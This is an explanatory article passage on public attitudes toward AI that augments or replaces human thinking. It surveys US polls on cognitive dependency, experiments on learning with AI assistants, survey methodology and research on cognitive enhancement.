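# Public attitudes toward AI that replaces or augments human thinking

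## What is the difference between augmenting human thinking and replacing it?

Pollsters, experimental psychologists and political philosophers study how people judge artificial intelligence (AI) that helps them reason, write or decide, and AI that does these things for them. Similar questions arose earlier about cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or implants to improve a healthy person's mental abilities. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made these everyday questions. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll for Elon University, found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% early in 2025. Most of the research is American, and its findings may not hold elsewhere.

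### Two uses of one technology

Augmentation means using technology to improve a person's thinking while the person still does the thinking. Replacement, or substitution, means using technology to do thinking the person would otherwise have done. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on compulsive information-seeking with AI, includes long-term effects in its definitions, so that augmentation preserves or builds a person's own capacity, while substitution leaves it unused and liable to weaken. The shift from one to the other can be gradual. A researcher might use AI to find a reference while making all the judgements herself, to summarise research she would otherwise have read, or to decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

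Economists use "augment" and "replace" differently. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which sorts work tasks country by country, defines both terms by the need for human labour, and counts a technology as augmenting a task only if it reduces the labour the task takes. A tool that made a lawyer think longer and better about a case would augment her thinking but would not meet that definition.

Augmentation and substitution are ways of using a product, and most AI products allow both. A student can have a chatbot quiz her on the causes of the First World War or write her essay about them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compares the two uses with one model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Nearly a thousand high-school students had access to it during maths practice, some through an ordinary chat window and some through a tutor with prompts designed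 to protect learning. Practice grades rose by 48% with the chat window and by 127% with the tutor. When they no longer had access, students who had used the chat window did 17% worse than students who had never had AI. The tutor largely prevented this drop.

Whether AI augments or replaces thinking depends on more than good design, because users can decline to think. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a small study in which people who used a chatbot that simply answered questions did better on an immediate test than people who used a Socratic chatbot, which prompts the user to reason. Most users of the Socratic chatbot had disengaged.

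An assistant that gives answers does not force anyone to stop thinking. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. About half were randomly given an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower and did not finish significantly faster. Screen recordings showed six ways of working with the assistant. Quiz averages ranged from 65% to 86% among programmers who asked it about concepts, asked for explanations along with code, or took its code and then worked to understand it, and from 24% to 39% among those who had it write the code, relied on it more and more as they went, or had it do their debugging. Only a handful of people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so the more curious programmers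 may have chosen the more engaged patterns. The random assignment supports only the overall difference between the two groups.

People can also misjudge whether AI is augmenting or replacing their thinking. Maier (2026) argues in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* that users mistake the quality of a fluent, well-organised product for a sign of their own understanding, when the AI supplied much of that quality. Her article is a conceptual review with no new data, but it gives a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether AI helps them think.

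Real work often mixes the two uses. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), on machine evaluation in organisations, gives the case of software that takes over routine screening, offers a second check on harder decisions, and also turns up disputed cases that nobody would otherwise have examined and that now need a human. (That last effect is a deduction in the paper, with no general evidence behind it yet.)

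Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorted conversations into five types in its March 2026 report: directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation and learning. Directive requests ("translate this document") and feedback loops ("make it more casual") count as automation, and the rest count as augmentation. By this measure, in Anthropic's January 2026 report, augmentation made up just over half of conversations on the Claude website, while automation dominated the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation, while the median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, a tool that works through long tasks on its own, took a single human prompt. Rounds of conversation are an imperfect sign of thought, though, because someone can ask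 for 13 changes of tone without considering the argument.

### The Human Agency Scale

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Human Agency Scale to describe the degrees between full automation and full human involvement. The scale rates how much a task needs a person, from H1 (least) to H5 (most), whereas the familiar levels of driving automation are based on what the machine can do. Shao and colleagues studied AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, and between January and May 2025 they collected ratings of 844 work tasks from 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations. They treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation, and they stress that a higher level is not in itself better.

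Suppose a city's housing department needs a memo on what a new rental law changes and what the department should do about it.

| Level | Role of the human | The memo |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None: the AI does the whole task | An agent finds the law, analyses it, writes the memo and sends it to the director. No analyst reads it first. |
| H2 | Minimal input | An analyst tells the agent what the department does, skims the draft and corrects a deadline. |
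| H3 | Equal partner, with a better result than either could reach alone | The agent compares the old and new laws clause by clause. The analyst works out which changes matter to local tenants and landlords, and they revise the draft together. |
| H4 | Input without which the AI cannot complete the task | The analyst interprets the unclear clauses and chooses the recommendation. The agent drafts to her outline and checks references. |
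| H5 | Essential throughout | The analyst reads the law, reasons it through and writes the memo, with the AI helping on a definition or a sentence as she directs it. |

The director might receive much the same memo at every level, but the analyst ends up knowing a great deal about the law at H5 and almost nothing at H1.

The scale measures human involvement, which is closely related to thinking but not the same. At H3, which the scale counts as augmentation, the analyst no longer compares the two laws herself. If she used to learn new statutes by making that comparison, the AI has replaced some of her thinking. At the high-involvement end of the scale, a person could be essential throughout a task only because the software needs someone to upload files and approve each step.

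The wording of the question also matters. To find how much collaboration workers wanted, Shao and colleagues asked how much "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who chooses H4 may think the AI would botch the memo alone, or she may want to keep control of the memo. The first is a performance-based objection, which should fade once the AI does the job well, while the second is a principle-based objection, which holds however well the AI works. Either could explain workers' most common choice, the equal partnership of H3. A follow-up question helps a little, since workers could tick reasons that included checking quality and controlling high-stakes decisions.

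### Effort, authority and the paid job

When people object to AI "replacing" humans, they may have in mind the effort of thinking, the authority to decide, or the paid job. People can lose any one of these without losing the others. If an AI agent writes a housing memo for an analyst, the analyst gives up the effort of thinking it through, but the director still decides what to do. A benefits officer who must follow a computer's score has lost the authority to decide, even if she still reasons through every application. And if a department cuts its analysts from four to one, three people lose their jobs, though the one who remains may use AI only to sharpen her own reasoning.

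Shao and colleagues asked workers separate questions about job loss, mental strain and control. Workers rated how worried they would be about losing their job if AI did a task completely. They could also say that they wanted a task automated because it was "stressful or mentally draining", or that they wanted to stay involved because they wished to control its high-stakes decisions.

Polls of the general public often don't distinguish between AI replacing people's jobs, their mental effort and their authority. Rainie and Anderson asked respondents to choose between two statements, and 64% agreed that by "replacing human beings in most tasks" AI will undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning. Those respondents could have been picturing unemployment, mental idleness or machines in charge, and we can't tell which from their answers. The other 36% chose the statement that AI will help people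 find greater purpose by freeing them from most *routine* tasks. The two statements are not true opposites, since a person who would gladly lose the routine work but hates the thought of losing the rest could sensibly agree with both. Another item in the same poll is much more exact because it concerns mental effort and not jobs or authority. In that item, 39% of LLM users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers "rather than thinking for themselves".

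### Attitudes, personal choices and rules for everyone

Surveys also differ in whether they ask about attitudes (favourable or unfavourable views), personal choices (what people do, or would do, in their own lives) or governance preferences (what rules people want for everyone).

American data show that attitudes toward AI, personal use of it and views on its governance can diverge, so it is risky to infer one from another. Roser's (2026) *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. Yet about two-thirds of adults use an LLM in any given week, according to Rainie and Anderson. Respondents to the September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted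 to slow the development of AI but not stop it. One person can, without contradiction, worry about AI, use it because her colleagues do, and favour a slower pace for everybody.

### Polls and experiments

In a probability-sample poll, the pollster draws at random from something like a list of addresses, so that each address has a known chance of selection. This is the usual way to estimate what share of a whole population holds a view. The method's weakness is that nobody knows how likely a selected person is to agree to join or keep answering, as the Pew Research Center notes of its own kind of panel.

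An opt-in online poll surveys volunteers who arrive through advertisements, websites that offer rewards, or panels they signed up for. It is a cheap way to reach particular groups, such as people in one occupation, but the volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that statistical weighting misses. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the answers that 29,937 US adults in three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels gave to the same questions in the summer of 2021. Across 28 benchmarks, facts for which a trustworthy outside figure exists, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

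Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, dispute the lesson many researchers draw and argue that a probability sample is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a survey firm that sells both probability and nonprobability polls, while Pew runs one of the panels in its own comparison. The dispute hardly matters for broad questions, since an error of six points cannot overturn a result of 52% against 9%, but it matters a good deal for a gap of four or five points.

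Shao and colleagues recruited workers through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, so their sample is opt-in, although its distribution across economic sectors resembles that of the US workforce. It is better evidence of which tasks workers would rather hand over than of the exact percentage of Americans who would hand over a given task. Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users is less representative of the public. Women made up 12% of respondents, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment. Anthropic describes the sample as unrepresentative.

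In a vignette experiment, researchers write a short story, vary one detail, and assign each participant at random to one version. Half might read that an analyst wrote a memo and had AI check it, and half that AI wrote the memo and the analyst checked it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if one group rates the analyst as markedly less competent, the changed detail is the cause. Researchers can therefore separate the effects of effort, authority and jobs, which a poll question blurs together. The experiment measures how people judge a stranger described in a few lines of text, which may be a poor guide to how they treat a real colleague or use AI themselves. If the participants are volunteers, the effect is real for them, but its size in the wider population remains uncertain.

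### Legitimacy and alignment targets

Political legitimacy has two main senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe in it and accept it. In the normative sense, which the philosopher John Rawls used, it is legitimate when its power over them is justified, which widespread acceptance alone does not show.

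An alignment target is what an AI system is meant to be faithful to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists candidates taken from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. If a student tells a chatbot to write her essay, a system faithful to her instructions writes it, while one faithful to her interest in learning might first ask her what she thinks.

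## What do people say when polls ask about AI and human thinking?

More Americans expect AI to make people worse at thinking than better, though the size of the gap depends on the kind of thinking. The most detailed answers come from a Pew Research Center poll of 5,023 US adults, conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025 and reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025). Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in society would make people better or worse at four things.

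| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

More than three times as many respondents expect AI to worsen people's creative thinking as expect it to improve it. On problem-solving, the pessimists lead by only nine points. The gap may be smaller partly because the question doesn't specify whether people can use AI while solving the problem. A respondent who pictures an engineer working with a chatbot could sensibly say that AI will make her better at solving problems, while one who pictures her working without it after she has come to rely on it could say that AI will make her worse. Their answers count as disagreement, though the first respondent is thinking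 of augmentation and the second of the after-effects of substitution.

Pew also asked how concerned respondents were, for society's sake, that AI use might leave people less able to do things for themselves. About half (51%) were extremely or very concerned, and another 31% were somewhat concerned. Far fewer (21%) were extremely or very concerned that people will miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI.

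Poll questions that list abilities may suggest ideas to respondents, so it helps to know what people say unprompted. Pew asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common theme, in 27% of answers, was the erosion of human skills and connections, ahead of inaccurate information (18%) and the difficulty of controlling AI (17%). One woman in her thirties wrote that much of humanity tends to "seek the path of least resistance", and that overcoming hardship forms character. Those who gave this reason make up about 15% of all adults. That is a minimum, because Pew asked only people with a strong view of AI's risks or benefits, and about a third of those who rated the benefits as low gave the same reason. But the theme also includes damage to relationships, so not all of the 15% had thinking in mind.

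A second poll produced the same ranking of abilities. In Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), majorities expected AI to harm creative thinking and relationships. Opinion on problem-solving and difficult decisions was more balanced but still leaned negative. The two polls are not entirely independent, because the institute worked with SSRS, the survey firm that had also done the interviewing for Pew.

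### Worry about cognitive dependency

The first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, is much larger and deals more directly with thinking. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged those that personally concerned them, and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Cognitive dependency, in which AI "leaves people unable to think for themselves", worried 56%. Only job loss worried more people (64%), and misinformation came third (52%).

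Anthropic's 56% includes everyone who was at least somewhat worried, the top four points of a five-point scale, so it doesn't show how many were very worried. Counting Pew's answers about doing things on one's own the same way would raise its figure from 51% to 82%. Some of the 26-point difference between 82% and 56% must come from the format, because Pew's respondents only had to say how much a given outcome concerned them, while Anthropic's first had to pick dependency from a long list. Losing the ability to do things on one's own is also a broader harm than losing the ability to think for oneself. The share of Americans who worry about this depends on how worry is measured. About 15% raise the subject themselves, around half are strongly worried, and four in five have at least some concern.

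Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 points for the national figures. That margin covers only random sampling error and leaves out the further error of opt-in samples, which averaged 5.8 points in Pew's 2021 comparison. Job loss probably worries more Americans than cognitive dependency does, but dependency's four-point lead over misinformation is less certain.

Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Since 56% of the public worried about dependency, about 11% of the public both worried and expected significant disruption, while about 15% expected it but did not worry.

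| | Would feel significant disruption | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about dependency | 11% | 45% | 56% |
| Not worried | 15% | 29% | 44% |
| Total | 26% | 74% | 100% |

Most of the people who would badly miss AI are not worried about depending on it. The largest group, 45% of the public, worry about dependency but don't rely much on AI themselves. Anthropic calls this a mostly anticipatory fear. The figures fit that reading, but they fit equally well if people are worried about others, such as their children, their pupils or younger staff at work.

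Disruption is a rough measure of dependency, though. A translator who would lose an hour a day without AI may still translate as well as she ever did, while a student who has never learned to structure an argument might not notice the loss of a chatbot until an exam. People who fear dependency may also avoid AI for that reason, so losing it would disrupt them little. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot separate these explanations.

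Some people believe the harm they fear is already happening. In the Public Record, educators worried more about dependency than any other occupational group except people in arts and design. In a separate Anthropic study of interviews with 81,000 Claude users around the world, educators were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than the average user to report seeing cognitive atrophy at first hand, presumably in their students. These are impressions, and it would take tests rather than polls to establish whether AI use weakens thinking.

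### One's own thinking and other people's

Rainie and Anderson's poll for Elon University, which ran from 14 to 18 May 2026, surveyed 1,505 US adults, of whom 1,163 used LLMs. Among all adults, 55% were not confident that people will keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, and 15% were confident. Among LLM users, 39% felt they were growing overly dependent on LLMs, and 51% said they felt lazy, or that they were taking easy shortcuts, at least some of the time. If users are the 65% of adults who had used an LLM in the past week, about a quarter of all adults feel they are growing overly dependent.

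The same users were far more likely to say that AI had improved their abilities than worsened them. On critical thinking, 42% said that using AI had improved theirs and 8% that it had worsened it. The figures were 45% and 8% for creativity, and 39% and 6% for decision-making. Even if all of the 8% who reported worse critical thinking also felt overly dependent, at least 31% of users felt overly dependent without reporting a decline in critical thinking. People may think of dependence as a bad habit that leaves the underlying skill intact, like taking the lift when they could manage the stairs. Or they may be wrong about the skill. If Maier is right that users take a fluent product as evidence of their own understanding, heavy users may struggle to notice a decline.

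Pew Research Center (2026) found that people were similarly optimistic about themselves in February 2026, when it asked 2,605 chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt various parts of their lives. On "how creative you are", 43% said chatbots help and 22% said they hurt. In a poll eight months earlier, by contrast, 53% expected AI to make *people* worse at creative thinking and 16% expected it to make them better. Chatbot users were still more negative about creativity than about other parts of their lives. No more than 10% thought chatbots made them less productive or less informed, and 15% thought chatbots hurt their relationships.

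The contrast between the two Pew questions doesn't prove much, because one asked everybody about society's future and the other asked people who had chosen to use chatbots about the present. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. On a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the top two points for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. The corresponding figures for benefits hardly varied, at 25.5%, 22.7% and 25.3%.

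AI might well be riskier for society than for any one person, since a bad election or a war can hurt a society without harming a given individual. The gap between "the average American" and "you personally" is harder to explain. Together, the respondents roughly represent the average American, so if everyone judged accurately, the two answers should be close, but they are ten points apart. Either many people exaggerate the danger to others or many underrate the danger to themselves, and a poll cannot show which. Eom and colleagues asked about AI's risks in general, but if the same gap exists in opinions about AI's effect on thinking, answers about what AI will do to "people" partly reflect what respondents think of others.

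Despite pessimism about AI's effect on people in general, 73% of Americans in Pew's June 2025 poll said they would let it assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks and activities. Only 13% would let it assist them a lot.

### Who worries more

Younger adults are more likely than older ones to expect AI to harm people's thinking. In June 2025, 61% of Americans under 30 said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. 57% of the younger group and 46% of the older group were highly concerned about AI's effect on people's ability to do things on their own.

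Part of the age gap comes from older people being less sure. In the February poll, reported by age in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 and 35% of those 65 and over expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, a gap of 13 points. But 21% of the older group answered "not sure", compared with 8% of the younger group. Without the unsure respondents, the figures are 52% and 44%, a gap of eight points.

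Younger chatbot users are also harder on what chatbots do to them. Pew gives the creativity answers as shares of all adults in each age group, which mixes people's opinions of chatbots with the question of whether they use them at all. Dividing by the share who use chatbots gives a clearer picture:

| Age | Use chatbots | Users who say chatbots help their creativity | Users who say chatbots hurt it |
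|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 38% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 44% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 48% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 43% | 9% |

The share who feel helped does not vary much with age, but the share who feel harmed is about three times as high among the youngest users as among the oldest. The figures for the oldest group are rough because so few of them use chatbots. Younger people may use chatbots more for coursework and early-career tasks in which they were supposed to come up with the ideas themselves. Interviews that SSRS held with 18-to-29-year-olds for the Project Liberty Institute give some support for this. Several of those interviewed worried about growing impatience, an unwillingness to learn by trial and error, and valuing ends over means.

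People who use AI a lot worry less. In the Public Record, 46% of those who used AI daily at work were worried about cognitive dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on education and skill development over the next ten years, and 40% expected a negative one. Among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 44% expected a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Among those who had not used it at all, 14% expected a positive effect and 49% a negative one. But even among daily users in the Project Liberty poll, fewer than half thought that AI would make people better at solving problems (46%) or making decisions (39%).

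These polls are snapshots, so they cannot show whether using AI makes people less worried or whether less worried people are more likely to use it. Adults under 30 use chatbots far more than pensioners do, yet they are gloomier about AI. In the Annenberg poll, 51% of under-30s expected it to have a bad effect on education and skills, against 29% of those 65 and over. Heavy use seems to go with a more favorable view of AI, but youth with a less favorable one. A breakdown by both age and use would be needed to show how 22-year-olds who use AI every day compare with those who avoid it.

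The pattern for education is less consistent. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), the Elon University centre behind Rainie and Anderson's poll, asked US adults in July 2025 how AI would affect human capacities by 2035, including metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and the "capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex concepts". Negative answers far outnumbered positive ones on both, and people with more formal education were more negative than others. The centre called this striking because educated people are usually more optimistic about new technology. They also use AI more often. In Pew's June 2025 poll, 46% of people with postgraduate degrees said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of those with a high-school diploma or less.

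But education made almost no difference to the general sense of risk in Eom and colleagues' poll, where 48.3% of people with a high-school education or less and 48.1% of those with a four-year degree saw AI as a high risk to society. If both results hold, educated Americans are no more afraid of AI in general than other Americans, but they are more afraid of what it will do to minds. This may be because they have more invested in mental skills.

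The Elon centre had put the same questions to technology experts six months earlier. The public was more pessimistic than the experts about metacognition, creative thinking, curiosity, and decision-making and problem-solving. The two groups were about equally worried about deep thinking. The experts who replied to the canvass were not a random sample, so the comparison applies only to them and not to technology experts in general.

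Americans' answers differ less by party than they do on most questions. In the Eom poll, 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. In the Annenberg poll, however, 46% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on education and skills.

### How answers have moved since 2021

The longest American series is the Pew Research Center's question on whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI, concerned* (2026) extends the series to June 2026, with 3,488 respondents. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

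| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise among adults overall happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's public release. The total has barely changed since, because shifts in two age groups have offset each other. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among under-30s, to a majority for the first time, and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The margin of error for a single age group is wider than the 1.8 points for the whole sample, but changes of 12 or 13 points are probably too big to be chance.

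A change in wording does not explain the jump. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", a phrase it dropped from 2022 onwards (Pew Research Center, 2026). The figure rose from 37% to 38% between those two surveys, then jumped in 2023, when the wording stayed the same.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks a different question, whether AI does more harm than good. The share of Americans who think it does fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's series is flat. The two may differ because people can change how they weigh harms and benefits without changing how uneasy they feel. The two polls agree on young adults. Gallup's figure for Americans aged 18 to 29 rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

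Both series are about AI in general. Pew's questions on creative thinking and problem-solving date from 2025, as does the Public Record, so it is too early to identify a trend in how people think AI affects the mind. Worry about AI's effect on thinking may or may not have followed the same path as worry about AI in general.

Individuals' answers can also change a good deal while the overall result stays steady. The Annenberg centre interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February–March and in June–July 2026. Across the two full samples, the share who expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative hardly moved, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, which means that their spring answers account for about 40% of the variation in their summer answers. Presumably some people had changed their minds, and others had given an offhand answer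 at least once.

People's reports of how often they used AI were no steadier than their opinions, with a correlation of 0.66, even though those reports concern their own behaviour over the past month. This suggests that the national percentages are more dependable than any one person's answer. Annenberg did not repeat the question on education and skills, so it is unknown how firmly individuals hold their views about thinking.

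### Outside the United States

Almost every figure so far is American. In June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). The comparison needs some care because Pew asked Americans some of the questions in March and others in June, using separate samples. For that reason, its international report leaves the United States out of parts of the analysis (Pew Research Center, 2025).

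People in countries with less concern about AI in daily life may still worry about its effect on thinking, for example when students use it to write essays. The closest thing to international evidence on this narrower worry is Anthropic's interview study of 81,000 Claude users, in which job loss and cognitive dependency were again among the top fears. Worry about cognitive dependency is therefore not limited to the American public. But the participants all used one company's product and agreed to be interviewed about it, so they are a poor guide to how common the worry is in any country.

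*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. About 28% of the studies covered the United States, followed by Germany (9.6%), the United Kingdom (9.2%) and China (8.4%), and about a tenth compared several countries. Research on attitudes to AI in general is thus more international than the polls on AI and thinking. However, the review used English search terms, so it will have missed some work in other languages.

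According to one summary of the existing literature, people tend to support AI more where it seems to augment human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in security and surveillance. The polls above mostly miss this distinction, so it is encouraging to find it in work from several countries. But the examples differ in other ways too. A scan that finds a tumour helps the patient, while a camera that picks a face out of a crowd may get that person arrested. Somebody could welcome the first and resist the second without caring who does the thinking. To separate concern about who does the thinking from concern about the consequences, researchers need an experiment that varies only who does the thinking.

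### What the wording does to the answer

Elon's pollsters made respondents choose between AI undermining people's sense of purpose (64%) and helping them find more of it (36%), with no middle ground and no way to answer "both", "neither" or "I don't know". In July 2025 the same centre had allowed such answers when it asked whether AI would change essential human traits for better or worse. The largest group, 41%, said for better and worse in fairly equal measure. Another 25% said mostly for the worse, 9% said mostly for the better, 5% expected little or no change, and 20% did not know.

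The polls asked about different subjects ten months apart, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it seems likely that many of the 64% were ambivalent and chose a side because the format required it. The 64% to 36% split is decent evidence that more Americans are pessimistic than optimistic about purpose, but poor evidence that two-thirds of them hold a settled view. In July 2025, pessimists also outnumbered optimists, by nearly three to one, but most people were neither.

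The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. Before asking about risk, Eom and colleagues told respondents, as part of a description of AI, that some of it "can replace humans for many tasks". Until 2026 Pew's standard first question described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Both descriptions are accurate, but they bring replacement to mind before respondents have expressed a view. Without a description, people supply their own idea of what AI is. When Pew dropped its description in February 2026 and asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. People who give the same answer about "AI" may therefore be thinking of different things.

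Critics of AI journalism also suspect that human-like language about AI, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", distorts what the public believes. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 US participants from the online platform Prolific. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading a randomly assigned packet of articles. The packets covered either LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch, and each came in two versions with the same content, one with human-like language and one without. In the human-like version of one passage about LLMs, for example, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and in the other version nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

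The language made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether people thought AI would replace human experts, whether humans would lose control of it, and whether it was good or bad for society. With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers.

The content of the articles did matter. A further group of 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they were more pessimistic about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence for the shift on society was very strong, as the data were more than 147,000 times as probable if opinion had changed as if it had not. The combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers barely changed. Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers only with its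 own earlier ones, so some readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly.

A poll taken in a week of alarming headlines might therefore produce more negative answers than one taken in a quiet week, at least on broad questions about AI and society. It is unclear whether worry about AI's effect on thinking would shift as easily, because none of the 13 outcomes concerned what AI does to people's own abilities. The experiment varied what people read beforehand but kept the questions the same, so it does not test the effect of wording in the Pew, Elon and Anthropic questions.

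## How do people judge technologies that improve the brain itself?

People are cautious about using drugs, brain stimulation, implants and gene editing to improve the brain, although few want a ban. These technologies are augmentation in the plainest sense, so this caution suggests that people's objections aren't limited to replacement.

Most of the evidence concerns imagined products. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) conclude in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* that most existing methods do little or nothing for the mental abilities of healthy adults, so researchers have to ask people about an imagined pill or implant that works. The largest experiments are American, but some studies are European.

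### Restoring lost ability and going beyond normal

Fitz, Nadler and colleagues (2013), in *Public Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement*, ran experiments with 4,011 people, nearly all American and the rest Canadian. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the sample was younger and more often male than the general population. Each person read one short story and answered questions about it on nine-point scales.

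One story is about Susan, a 42-year-old magazine editor, and a pill that would improve her attention but might occasionally cause mild insomnia. Some participants read that her mental abilities were normal, and others that they had declined slightly but were still normal for her age. Participants thought the pill was more worth the risk when her abilities had declined. Another 255 people read the same story with a device that passes a weak electric current through the scalp, and they also thought it was more worth the risk when her abilities had declined. Ratings for the pill and the device hardly differed.

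Both Susans are normal and would get the same pill, so readers were responding to whether it would restore her to her earlier level, or perhaps to her greater need for it. *Bottom Up Ethics* (Bard, Gaskell and colleagues, 2018) cites a later study that found the same preference for restoration across twelve mental, emotional and social abilities.

Enhancement can also change how people see the user. Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019), in *Human or Robot?*, found that participants dehumanised people who raised their mental abilities beyond normal levels, seeing them as robotic and lacking in emotion. Participants did not dehumanise people who used the same products to regain lost abilities. Seeing users as robotic also reduced participants' own interest in the products. The effect weakened when the researchers emphasised that people might want to enhance themselves to help others.

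Fitz and colleagues found a similar but weaker result. Readers thought the pill was more worth the risk for a cancer scientist than for a magazine editor. But the gap between a weapons scientist and the editor fell just short of statistical significance, and ratings for the two scientists did not differ reliably. Readers may have cared about the good cancer research does, or may have assumed that a cancer scientist would understand the pill's dangers.

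### Effort and merit

A pill can support effort or make it unnecessary, which is the closest parallel in this research to the difference between augmentation and substitution. Fitz and colleagues tested whether this difference matters to people with a story about two young men in the same study group preparing for a standardised exam. A pill that would help costs $1,200, and only the wealthier man can afford it. His money comes from his family in half of the versions and from summer job savings in the other half. The pill either makes studying feel effortless or works only if he spends the extra waking hours studying.

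The researchers asked 535 people how fair it was that one student could afford the pill and the other could not. The scenarios varied whether the student had earned the money or got it from family, and whether the pill required hard study or worked without effort. People rated the advantage significantly fairer when the student had earned the money and the pill required study than in the other three combinations, which did not differ reliably from one another. So people preferred a pill that demands effort to one that replaces it, but only when the student had earned the money.

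In another story, an engineer up for promotion has a project that needs about ten hours of work a day, but he carpools and can stay at the office for only eight. He reads about a pill that helps people hold more information in their heads. In one version he doesn't take it, fails to finish and gets a mediocre review. In another he doesn't take it but works harder, finishes and gets a glowing review. In the last he takes the pill, finishes comfortably and gets the same glowing review.

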